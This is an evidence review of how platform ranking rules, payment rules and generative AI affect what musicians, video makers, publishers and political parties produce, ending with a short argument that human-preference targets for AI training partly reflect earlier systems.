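
Evidence is mixed on whether popular music was already becoming more uniform before streaming. *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music* (Serrà, Corral and colleagues, 2012) found that timbre, the tone colour that distinguishes a piano from a guitar, had become more uniform and recordings had become louder. Its data cover 464,411 songs from 1955 to 2010, according to *On computational approaches to Pop music culture* (2026), so most of the change came before streaming. *The Evolution of Popular Music* (2015),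 which covers the US Hot 100 from 1960 to 2010, found that diversity dipped in the early 1980s but did not steadily decline. *Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music* (2019) found that hits had grown more alike in some periods and less alike in others.

Researchers disagree partly because they define diversity differently. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (2019) counts how many different albums reach the chart in a year. By that measure, streaming reduced diversity in the United States after Billboard began including streams in its album chart in 2014–15. The effect was weaker in Britain and the Netherlands, and there was none in Germany. But the count doesn't measure how much the albums differ in style, and a chart with few albums can still include jazz, metal and rap.

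Lyrics have clearly changed. *Song lyrics have become simpler and more repetitive* (Parada-Cabaleiro, Mayerl and colleagues, 2024) draws on the lyrics of 353,320 English-language songs from 1970 to 2020 and analyses a sample of 12,000 in detail. The ratio of repeated to unrepeated lines nearly doubled in pop and rose even faster in rap, according to Scientific American's *Song Lyrics Really Are Getting Simpler and More Repetitive, Study Finds*. Choruses also took up more of each song. An *Author Correction* later revised the paper's wording on vocabulary and song structure but still describes a trend towards simplicity.

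This trend is weak evidence about recommendation, because it covers 50 years and streaming was widespread for only the last few. Eva Zangerle, the study's senior author, suggests that streaming may play a role because listeners can sample every song on an album, so each one has to be catchy. That is reasonable, but the study doesn't test it.

Simpler songs also aren't necessarily more alike. Two songs can each repeat a single line 20 times and still have little in common if one is about a divorce and the other about a car. Measuring similarity requires comparing songs with each other. *Semantic Homogenization in Italian Popular Music* (2026) does this with software that represents the meaning of lyrics as numbers, and reports that lyrics at a prominent Italian festival have converged. But festival songs are a narrow sample, and they may reflect what the organisers and contestants think suits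 the event.

*Decoding Musical Evolution Through Network Science* (2025) represents pieces of music as networks of notes and finds that recent music is less complex than music from before 1950. But the older pieces it studies include much more classical music and jazz, and the newer ones include more rock, pop and electronic music. The paper acknowledges that this difference in genres may explain part of the result.

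### A more varied catalogue can have more similar hits

Most of these studies cover only charting or well-known songs. Spotify added about 930,000 songs in all of 2017 and now receives more than 100,000 a day. The full catalogue could be growing more varied while the hits become more alike, even if no musician changed style.

Hits can converge through selection alone, even as the catalogue becomes more varied. In a simplified example, only length matters, listeners' ideal is 3:20, and the 50 songs closest to it become hits. At first there are 1,000 songs, spread evenly between two and six minutes, and the hits fall within a range of about 12 seconds. Then cheap recording and free uploading expand the catalogue to 10,000 songs, spread evenly between one and nine minutes. The range of lengths in the catalogue has doubled, but so many songs are now near the ideal that the 50 hits fall within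 about 2.4 seconds of each other.

Some evidence suggests that simpler songs are more likely to become hits when listeners have more choice. Varnum, Krems and colleagues (2021), in *Why are song lyrics becoming simpler?*, studied 14,661 popular American songs from 1958 to 2016 and found that lyrics were simpler in years with more new songs. Varnum thinks people facing many options prefer those that are easier to take in. The researchers controlled for several other social changes, but lyrical simplicity and the number of new songs both rose over the same decades, so something they didn't measure could have caused both.

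The example assumes that everyone has the same ideal. If tastes differ and the platform helps people find music that suits them, more kinds of song can become popular, which might explain why Bourreau and colleagues saw variety rise. Coavoux and Aussant (2025) used 2018 survey data from France to match people who used streaming services with similar people who didn't, and found that the users had more diverse tastes in music, films and television. But people with broad tastes may also be more likely to subscribe.

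Playlists may have helped a wider group of musicians find an audience. Aguiar and colleagues found that independent labels' share of promotion on new-music playlists rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020. The number of places on those playlists roughly doubled, which gave Spotify room to try out more independent songs and promote the ones people liked. Spotify may also have had a financial motive, since independent music is thought to cost it less. More promotion gives independent labels more reason to release music. The new songs don't necessarily sound different, because an independent label can copy a hit as easily as a major label can.

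## What did video makers, publishers and political parties do when platforms changed their rules?

The effects of recommender systems on creators are easier to test in video, news and politics than in music. Songs changed over decades, while many possible causes were also changing. But video, news and political content appears on platforms that sometimes change a rule on a known date, so researchers can compare what the same creators made before and after.

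### YouTube's ten-minute rule

In the mid-2010s, a YouTuber could put one ad break in a video shorter than ten minutes and as many as they liked in a longer one. Most didn't know this. In November 2015, YouTube launched a tool for placing ads that kept the option always visible on the editing screen. The rule hadn't changed, but many creators learned about it from the tool. By anecdotal accounts, each ad earned $3 to $5 per thousand views.

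Kerkhof (2021) used this change to test whether advertising makes creators more alike, in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*. The dataset covers 15,877 German YouTubers whose videos had typically run under ten minutes, and the 1.35 million videos they uploaded between January 2013 and January 2017. Creators attach keywords to their videos to help people find them. For each month and category, Kerkhof ranked these keywords by the views they attracted, and counted a video as mainstream if it had a keyword from the top 1%.

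After November 2015, creators who ran ads began to make more videos just over ten minutes long, while creators without ads did not. This is good evidence that creators adapted to the rules, since it's hard to think of another reason for ten minutes to matter.

The effect on subject matter is harder to measure, because a creator who cares a lot about money might both lengthen their videos and chase popular topics. When Kerkhof simply compared the creators who started making longer videos with those who didn't, there was practically no difference in how mainstream their content became. The main analysis therefore uses the length of each creator's videos before the new tool arrived. Creators whose videos ran nine minutes could reach the ten-minute threshold more easily than those whose videos ran three, and neither group had chosen that length with the threshold in mind.

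Among the 10,599 creators who ran ads, each extra minute of earlier length made a creator 2.9 percentage points more likely to shift towards videos of 10 to 14 minutes. It also made their later videos 0.6 points less likely to be mainstream. If earlier length affects content only by making the threshold easier to reach, dividing one figure by the other gives the effect on the creators who shifted:

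*0.6 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 0.2, or about 20 percentage points*

About 45% of videos were mainstream to begin with, so this is a fall of nearly half.

Kerkhof's explanation is that ads put viewers off. Someone who dislikes the ads in a make-up tutorial can easily find another tutorial, but a fan of antique clock repair has fewer alternatives, so a creator who wants to run more ads has a reason to find a niche. The other results fit this explanation. The creators who shifted moved away from topics that many others covered, and their audiences became more stable. The effect came from channels with at least 1,000 subscribers, which had the most to gain from extra ads. These creators mostly added videos, about two a month, and cut their mainstream ones only slightly.

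So in the clearest case of creators responding to a platform's rule, the rule affected payment, the ranking didn't change, and variety increased. Advertising revenue doesn't always increase variety. Kerkhof cites a 2013 study by Sun and Zhu, which found that bloggers on a Chinese platform covered more popular topics once they received a share of ad revenue. The ads on those blogs were unobtrusive, so readers had little reason to leave and bloggers had little reason to find a niche.

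The 20-point figure applies only to creators whose decision depended on how close they already were to ten minutes. It also relies on keywords, which a creator can change without changing the video. The number of ads may not have risen much either. In a sample of 500 channels, the share of long videos with more than one ad break went from 17.7% to 20.7%, which seems a small change to cause such a large move away from popular topics. Creators can add ads to old videos, though, so the real increase may have been larger. The version in *The Economic Journal*, Kerkhof (2024), reaches the same conclusion about variety.

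### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed, the scrolling list where people spent most of their time on the site. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to get people to interact with friends and family and spend less time passively consuming professional content. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz, reports another motive, based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

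The company measured "meaningful" interaction with a points system:

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Under these weights, a holiday photo with 200 likes would earn 200 points, while a post that started an argument and drew 20 likes and 10 long comments would earn 320. Reportedly, an angry comment earned as many points as a friendly one. The new ranking also boosted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares.

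That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that the most divisive content was going viral. BuzzFeed's "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising the post or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had trouble finding readers for its articles on self-care and animals. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

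Political parties made similar complaints. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India told them much the same. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

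If the Polish estimate is right, it is a clear case of adaptation. The ranking may also have encouraged new parties to enter politics. Poland's far-right Confederation formed in late 2018 and won 7% of the vote a year later. Tomasz Grabarczyk, the head of its social media team, said the party's success was "70% thanks to Facebook" in a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). He thought the party was simply "good with emotional messages". A party like this doesn't need to adapt because its usual style already suits the ranking.

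### What the documents can establish

The documents are good evidence that publishers and parties told Facebook they were changing their posts, and that some of the company's data scientists believed them. The publishers and parties complained in private, so their complaints are unlikely to be just public relations. But they also wanted something from Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that attacks its opponents may prefer to blame an algorithm. As reported, the documents include no count of what parties posted before and after the change.

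Outside data only partly support the account in Facebook's report. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, analysed Polish parties' public posts for The Washington Post. He found that negative posts became more likely to be widely shared after 2018. However, the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the main page of the ruling Law and Justice party became more positive after 2018. Neither change matches the shift described in Facebook's report, but the report didn't name the party. Much of the online fighting also took place on unofficial pages, which Batorski didn't study.

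Other data have similar problems. A security firm found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in 15 months. But the count starts in autumn 2017, before the ranking changed, with the clashes over Catalan independence, which would probably have led to many insults on any platform. In the United States, researchers found that shares of local Republican parties' posts had doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties by the first half of 2019, even though the Democrats posted more often (Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*). Nothing similar happened on Twitter, which makes a general shift in political mood a less likely explanation. One of the researchers, Kevin Reuning, said they couldn't identify the cause without access to the algorithm. In any case, shares measure how audiences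 responded rather than what the parties wrote.

Facebook's main defence, as a spokesperson told Fox Business, was that a ranking change is not "the source of the world's divisions". In a memo about the expected coverage, Facebook argued that American polarisation began decades before social media, and that polarisation had fallen in some countries where many people use it. These are reasonable replies to the claim that Facebook caused polarisation, but they don't address the narrower claim that parties changed their posts to suit the ranking, which could be true even if no voter became more extreme as a result.

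The company called the American study's findings "implausible" because the 2018 change reduced the amount of public content in the feed, including posts from political parties. But losing reach could itself push a party to write posts that provoke outrage. Nina Jankowicz, a researcher on central and eastern Europe, told Hagey and Horwitz that parties there had found it harder to reach their own supporters through their pages, which gave them a reason to write posts that would attract comments and shares.

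Some publishers gave up on Facebook. More than a dozen publishing executives said the 2018 change finally convinced them that they couldn't rely on it for traffic. The local news site Topix had lost 53% of its visitors within six months.

### Two headlines for the same story

Many newspapers run an article under one headline in print and another online, which allows a better comparison because only the online headline has to do well on Facebook. In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) matched the two versions at major American newspapers and looked at what happened after 19 July 2022, when Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to show less political content.

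Shen scored each headline's slant by whether its phrases are more common among Democrats or Republicans in Congress. Each extra point of slant in a print headline was associated with a gap between the two versions of 0.71 points before the announcement and 0.41 points in the three weeks afterwards. Average views per post fell by about a quarter, but the share of viewers who engaged didn't change noticeably, so readers' tastes probably hadn't shifted. The papers posted about as often as before, and the emotional tone of their headlines didn't move closer to print. Shen found no significant effect when repeating the test on dates without an announcement.

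This is fairly good evidence that newspapers respond to the ranking, but weaker evidence that the ranking had made them more partisan. In another of Shen's regressions, stories with slanted print headlines got more slanted headlines online after the announcement, compared with stories with neutral print headlines. Editors may simply have stopped rewriting headlines for Facebook, and some of the earlier rewriting had apparently removed political phrases.

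The measure of slant is also crude. The New York Times ran one story online as "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act", which scores −7.17, well to the left. The print headline, "Republicans' Four-Step Plan for Dismantling the Care Act", scores 0, though few readers would find it less partisan. Shen also modeled readers, newspapers and Facebook, and concluded that changes to Facebook's algorithm could remove roughly 90% of the slant that papers add online. That estimate depends on the same scores, so it warrants considerable caution.

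Earlier ranking changes seem to have broadened political coverage. Facebook updated the News Feed in December 2013 and August 2014 to show more high-quality news. *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (Garz and Szucs, 2023) found that the political viewpoints in each German newspaper's posts then became less concentrated, by about half a standard deviation.

### Do likes teach people to be angry?

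Ranking can also influence creators through the reactions they receive. If a platform shows angry posts to more people, those posts will probably get more likes, and the people who wrote them may learn to write more.

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested the last step in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). They collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and half about an airline passenger dragged off a plane by staff. They trained software to recognise moral outrage, then checked whether people expressed more of it the day after their outrage had received many likes and shares. They adjusted for how often each person tweeted, how many followers they had and how much outrage they had expressed over the past week.

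When the likes and shares for someone's outrage doubled, they expressed only 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. People with a shorter history on Twitter responded more, perhaps because the others had already learned what their followers liked. Feedback had less effect in politically extreme networks, where outrage was common and people seemed to match those around them.

An ongoing scandal could produce both the likes and the next day's outrage, but the result held up when the researchers allowed for events on particular days. In two experiments on a simulated version of Twitter, with 240 participants in total, rewarding outrage again led to more of it. This supports one step in the argument about Facebook, but neither part of the study tested the effect of changing the ranking.

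### Giving creators a bigger audience at random

Platforms can test the effect of ranking directly by choosing some creators at random and showing their work to more people. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks in September 2021, Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of a random third of them by 16. Over the following two weeks, these users spent about 1% more time on the site than the others. The researchers also estimate that receiving more engagement led people to tweet more.

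The effects varied widely between users. During the boost, the chosen users received 724 likes, replies and retweets on average, compared with 269 for the rest. But the median was 8 in both groups, so even a sixteenfold boost did very little for a typical user. Each extra like, reply or retweet led the average person to spend about 8 more seconds on Twitter, while the most responsive 1% spent over two minutes more.

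A boost like this can't work for everyone. If Twitter multiplied every score by 16, the order of the posts would stay the same.

Hu, Huang and Zhang studied a similar experiment on an Asian short-video platform in 2022 (*Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*). Creators with fewer than 1,000 followers received 266% more exposure and made 5.9% more videos, with no loss of quality.

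Going viral seems to have a much bigger effect. Srinivasan (2023) found that people on Reddit and TikTok more than doubled their output for a month after one of their posts went viral. The effect may be bigger because a viral post brings sudden attention that its author can hardly miss.

Recommendations can also affect creators by changing what they watch. For a week in January 2021, a large video platform stopped recommending some of its most popular creators to a random tenth of its users. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues report in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production* that those users watched 1.3% less but uploaded 2.7% more videos. The researchers think that seeing mostly very popular creators discourages people from posting. Another possible explanation is that people who watch less have more time to film.

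None of these experiments rewarded one kind of content over another, so they can't show whether creators change what they make. They do allow a rough estimate of how much ranking might shift the mix of videos by encouraging some creators to post more. Suppose angry and calm creators each make half of a platform's videos and get half the views, and the platform gives the angry creators the same boost as in Hu and colleagues' experiment. If the angry creators then make 5.9% more videos and nothing changes for the calm ones, the angry share of uploads rises from 50% to 51.4%, while the angry share of views rises to about 79%. In the short run, then, the platform's choice of which videos to show could matter far more than any change in what creators upload. The effect on uploads might grow over several years as calm creators give up or start making angry videos, but these experiments lasted only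 weeks.

### Which evidence is strongest?

| Case | Did the ranking change? | Evidence on what creators made | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad breaks, 2015 | No, creators learned of a payment rule | Video lengths and keywords | Keywords may not reflect content |
| Facebook, 2018 | Yes | Mostly testimony | No comparison group |
| Facebook, 2022 | Yes | Headlines in print and online | Crude measure of slant |
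| Outrage on Twitter | No | Tweets | Likes were random only in small experiments |
| Random boosts | Yes | Amount only | No reward for a particular kind of content |

The evidence is weakest for the best-known case, Facebook's 2018 change. It is still plausible that the change made political parties' posts angrier. Shen's results suggest that publishers adjust to Facebook's ranking within weeks, Brady and colleagues found that people repeat what gets likes, and several parties in different countries independently described the same incentive. But there is no good estimate of how much angrier the parties' posts became. The random boosts are the best evidence that ranking affects creators at all, and the YouTube case is the best evidence that a platform's rules can change what they make. No study here randomly rewards one kind of content on a real platform and measures whether creators make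 more of it.

### How creators learn what gets rewarded

Creators respond to how they think a platform works, which may differ from how it actually works. YouTube's ten-minute rule had little effect on most creators until a redesigned editing screen drew their attention to it.

Most creators learn partly from their own statistics, which can mislead them. In the Twitter experiment, users could see their likes and replies but not how often Twitter had shown their tweets. Someone whose joke did unusually well could not have known that a random draw had multiplied its score by 16, and might reasonably have concluded that people wanted more jokes.

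Creators also watch each other. Peretti's complaint drew on other publishers' results as well as BuzzFeed's. Large organisations hire specialists for this work. The New York Times appointed its first social media editor in 2009, and in 2023 it advertised for an editor to help its stories appear in search results. Smaller creators can buy advice, as songwriters do from Hit Songs Deconstructed. But not everyone wants the largest possible audience. Mears interviewed 60 creators of videos designed to go viral, and argues in *Bringing Bourdieu to a Content Farm* that reaching more people can lower a creator's status.

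Creators develop what researchers call folk theories, informal beliefs about how an algorithm works, which can be wrong. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign, believed that Facebook's talk of a "healthy" feed was a pretext for reducing the spread of conservative videos. He could have been right about videos, but his theory doesn't fit what happened to local parties. After the 2018 change, local Republican parties' posts gained shares relative to Democratic ones.

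A mistaken theory about the algorithm can change what creators do as much as a correct one. For *The Pin of Shame*, Shim and Jhaver (2025) interviewed 20 creators who had pinned hostile comments to the top of their comment sections. They did this mostly to shame the commenter or get support from followers, but some also hoped the replies would lead the algorithm to promote the post. Pinning made the hostile comment the first one viewers saw, whether or not these creators were right about the algorithm.

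People don't always act on these theories. Shim and Jhaver (2026), in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, asked 584 creators how they would deal with a hateful comment. On average, creators thought that replying would help them most with the algorithm. This belief didn't predict which option they said they would choose, but concern for their emotional safety and public image did. Creators may act differently from how they answered in the survey when their income depends on the choice.

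Creators may also carry on as before when the ranking changes. By October 2020 Facebook had cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero. A year later, Grabarczyk's team at Confederation had noticed little difference.

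## Are language models and music generators changing what people make?

Many people now regularly read text from language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have probably picked up some of its vocabulary. Unlike in the earlier cases, no ranking or payment rule rewards them for this. Rewards matter more for publishers, who may reshape web pages so that AI search engines cite them, and for people who use AI to produce songs and videos in bulk. The evidence that people have changed what they do is strongest for speech. For music and video, the evidence mostly shows that there is more content.

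### The rise and fall of "delve"

Early versions of ChatGPT used some words unusually often, especially "delve". *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people had started saying them more often too. The researchers identified the words by asking GPT models to polish human-written texts and comparing the two versions. They then searched the transcripts of 824,634 English-language podcast episodes, which run to April 2026 in the updated study.

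To estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they used a method called synthetic control. They took other words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and weighted them so that the combination followed the same path as "delve" before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The gap that opened afterwards is the estimated effect:

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | Last six months of data |
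|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

The rise is clearest in science and technology. The 9% rise in the general sample could easily be chance, and the word became slightly less common in sports podcasts.

Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts after its release, 13 of them clearly so. The researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates and found no such rise, which is good evidence that the change wasn't part of an existing trend.

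Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, by which time many people had learned to treat it as a sign of AI-written text. The word then became less common than it would have been without ChatGPT. Newer GPT models also use it less. Yakura and colleagues suggest that both factors contributed to the decline, and that some speakers now avoid the word. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and stayed more common than they would otherwise have been.

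### Imitation or undisclosed use?

A writer can paste in a chatbot's words without adopting them, but people can't do that in the middle of a conversation. Yakura and colleagues therefore kept only episodes in which speakers talked back and forth, and trained software to recognise unscripted speech from the audio with about 90% accuracy. Some scripted episodes probably got through, and a host who prepared questions with ChatGPT might repeat its phrasing even when not reading aloud.

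An experiment with 496 people avoids this problem. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two randomly chosen synonyms for each thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

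People pick up words from a chatbot without meaning to, and they pick up words from each other to a similar degree. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts beyond a single session.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech, smaller than the spikes in writing. The paper suggests that language models may partly be amplifying words that were already becoming popular. Settling the question would require following the same speakers for years and recording how much AI-generated text they read, which would be extremely difficult.

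The cause of changes in writing is even harder to identify. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news articles from 2020–2021 with those from 2023–2024. The words most associated with AI became 15.1% more common on average, while matched comparison words became 4.5% less common. The change ranged from an 89% rise in Romanian to falls in eight languages.

A rise of this size could occur even if no journalist changed their own vocabulary. Suppose a word appears 10 times per million words in articles that people write unaided and 60 times per million in articles edited with AI. If journalists use AI to edit 3% of articles, the average rises to 11.5 per million, an increase of 15%. The news study shows that published language changed, but it can't distinguish journalists imitating AI from journalists using it without disclosure.

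### Writing for AI search

AI search engines answer a question in a few paragraphs and link to a handful of sources. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) explains that publishers worry people will read the answer and never visit their sites, so being cited has become valuable. Changing a page to make a citation more likely is called generative engine optimization. The methods researchers have tested include adding statistics, citing credible sources and adopting a more authoritative tone, according to *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025). The researchers rewrite the pages themselves in these tests, so the results show what publishers could gain from such changes but not whether publishers have made them.

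*What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) has the best data on real pages. Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity commercial questions every day for 90 days, collecting 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. In the larger of their two datasets, on home internet in the United States, 43% of pages on the most-cited quarter of websites had a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ), compared with 23% on the least-cited quarter.

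Consultants often recommend FAQ blocks, and this gap makes the advice look sound. But popular websites get cited more for many reasons. When Chen and Koudas compared pages from the same website, the apparent benefit disappeared:

| Feature | Difference in citations across websites | Within the same website |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
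| Markup that labels content for machines | +7.5% | −5.3% |

None of the differences within websites is statistically significant. A publisher who adds an FAQ block because the most-cited sites have one may be making the same mistake as the students in Goren and colleagues' experiment, who copied whatever ranked first.

Pages whose titles and paragraphs closely matched the questions people asked got more citations, even compared with other pages on the same site. Pages whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to the question got 15.5% more citations. This gives publishers a reason to write pages around likely questions, though other differences between the pages could explain the result.

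Publishers would struggle to learn by trial and error what makes ChatGPT cite a page. The page features that Chen and Koudas measured explain only 2.8% of the variation in citations between pages of the same site. ChatGPT also writes new search queries for each answer, and the pages it cites change over time. Two-week periods ten weeks apart shared only 14% of this variation in citations.

Chen and Koudas downloaded each page once, so they could measure how common FAQ blocks are but not whether anyone added them for AI search. Many websites had FAQs long before ChatGPT existed. Publishers have a clear incentive to write for AI search, and an industry sells advice on how to do it, but neither fact shows that publishers have changed their pages much. Comparing archived copies of the same pages from before and after 2022 would be a better test.

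### Half the uploads, few of the plays

The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to the company press release *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). On peak days, these tracks make up more than half of the new music it receives. Their share first passed 50% in mid-2026, according to *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026).

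AI-generated tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning they were faked to collect royalties. If 85% of current streams are also fake, real plays of this music make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. The company sells its detection software to others, so it has a commercial reason to publicise the problem, but its low listening figures don't exaggerate the music's popularity.

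The figures also suggest that Deezer's recommender isn't what attracts the uploads, since they kept growing after Deezer began excluding AI-generated tracks from its recommendations in 2025. Uploaders may be hoping for recommendations on other services, because distributors usually send a track to many services at once. But someone who fakes plays doesn't need a recommender. As with the 30-second rain recordings, much of the incentive comes from how services pay.

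Listening could be higher on services that do recommend this music. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. The survey itself covered a different group of people, and 74% of the streaming users in it thought they had none. Having one such track in a large library is weak evidence of how often people play it.

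Spotify doesn't give comparable shares in its announcements. In 2025 it said it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in 12 months. That total isn't limited to AI-generated music, because Spotify also counts duplicates and artificially short tracks as spam. In October 2026 it said it had also taken more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks out of recommendations, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026).

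### What streaming services do about it

Listeners can't do much of the filtering themselves. In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97% of people couldn't tell AI-generated songs from a human-made one. Services have instead adopted quite different rules, according to Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, and PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*:

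| Service | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Deezer | Labels fully AI-generated music and doesn't recommend it; deletes tracks linked to fake plays or unplayed for six months |
| Spotify | Labels AI-generated artist identities and doesn't recommend them by default; still pays royalties on genuine plays |
| Tidal | Pays nothing for fully AI-generated tracks |
| Apple Music and Amazon Music | Mostly rely on checks before distributors deliver a track |
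| YouTube Music | Labels AI-generated music |

These rules create their own incentives. Spotify bases its "AI Persona" badge on an artist's public identity rather than how they made the music, and its reviewers look for photorealistic AI-generated people. An uploader might avoid the badge by replacing a generated face with a logo, without changing the music. Spotify's separate spam filter could still catch the tracks, because it also uses listeners' behaviour, upload patterns and the results of AI detection tools.

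Tidal's rule removes the royalty incentive more directly, if its software can reliably identify the tracks. But an uploader could add a human vocal so that the track is no longer fully AI-generated.

### Trying a thousand songs at once

Cheap production changes how creators can learn what a platform rewards. Suppose a musician spends $1,000 recording one song. At $6 per thousand streams, the song needs about 167,000 streams to break even. Someone who generates 1,000 tracks at 10 cents each spends $100, and recovers it if one track reaches about 17,000 streams, even if nobody plays the rest.

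Someone who uploads generated music can find out what ranks well by trial and error, without a theory of why. They can vary the intro, tempo and mood, see which track does well, and generate a thousand more like it the next day. A band that releases a few songs a year might need a decade to run 30 such trials. This is technically entry, since the uploader adds new songs and nobody has to alter an existing one, but the catalogue moves towards what ranks well just as it would if creators were adapting.

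Video production has also sped up. In *After One-Click Video* (2026), Zou and Xu describe a wave of explainer videos that people make by having a language model write a program to draw each frame. A five-minute science video used to take Zou's team five days. They can now make three to five a day if they check each one, or about 20 if they only care how the videos look. This is one team's experience, and platforms haven't published figures on how many such videos there are.

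Testing a video uses up viewers' attention, which limits how much faster the loop can get. Zou and Xu describe platforms showing a new video to perhaps 100 people, then to 500 if it does better than similar ones, and so on. If uploads grow tenfold and viewers spend no more time on untested videos, each video gets 10 test viewers instead of 100. For a video that half of viewers finish, the typical error in the measured completion rate rises from 5 percentage points to 16. The platform then picks out good videos less reliably, and uploaders learn less from each attempt.

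Zou and Xu explore this in a toy model where 5% of new videos are good. At first, almost everything that passes three rounds of testing is good. When mediocre videos increase uploads tenfold, only about 12% of what passes is good. If the extra videos are designed to do well in the tests, tripling uploads is enough to lower that share to about 7%. These numbers depend on invented settings, and in most versions of the model the tipping point came between 3 and 40 times the original volume. The decline is believable, but a real platform could also use a creator's track record or software that evaluates the video itself.

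Platforms may speed up the loop further by offering creators AI assistants and trend predictions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, warn that such tools could also make the loop harder to audit. They built a simulator to study the tools, but don't provide field evidence of these effects.

### Have human musicians responded?

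Many musicians use AI in their work. Spotify says it receives tens of thousands of credits a day that disclose AI use in vocals, lyrics or production. These credits show that musicians' methods are changing, but not that their songs sound different or that musicians are responding to the large amount of generated music.

So far, AI-generated tracks give human musicians only a small financial reason to respond, at least on Deezer. Even if these tracks took 3% of the plays that count towards royalties, and all of those plays would otherwise have gone to human musicians, the musicians' income from the royalty pool would fall by only 3%. The real loss is probably smaller, because Deezer doesn't pay for plays it identifies as fake. But a study by CISAC, which represents authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy forecasts that nearly 25% of creators' revenues will be at risk by 2028.

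The pressure could be greater for musicians who make background music. A company that would once have paid for a recording session, as Perfect Fit Content's suppliers did, could generate similar tracks for almost nothing. If that drives musicians out of the genre, the first sign would be fewer new releases by human artists, even as total releases keep rising.

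## What follows for AI systems built to satisfy human preferences?

Many AI systems learn their goals from what people choose, rate or say they want. For example, a recommender may learn to predict plays, and a chatbot may learn from people's ratings of its answers. If creators adapt their work to a ranking or payment rule, the plays and ratings will partly reflect that rule, even if nobody's taste has changed.

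The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers take the target from people's choices, ratings or stated wants.
2. People choose and rate from a menu, meaning the set of options they can choose from at the time.
3. Creators made part of that menu to suit an earlier system.
4. So the target depends partly on the earlier system, and isn't an independent test of that system or of its successors.

Satisfying human preferences may still be the right target. If a teacher lets a pupil pick the exam questions, the mark may still be right, but it is weaker evidence of what the pupil knows.

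### How well do the premises hold?

Developers mostly take their targets from choices and ratings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the dominant practice in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare a chatbot's answers, software learns from those comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that the software rates highly. There are exceptions, such as training a model to write code that passes a test.

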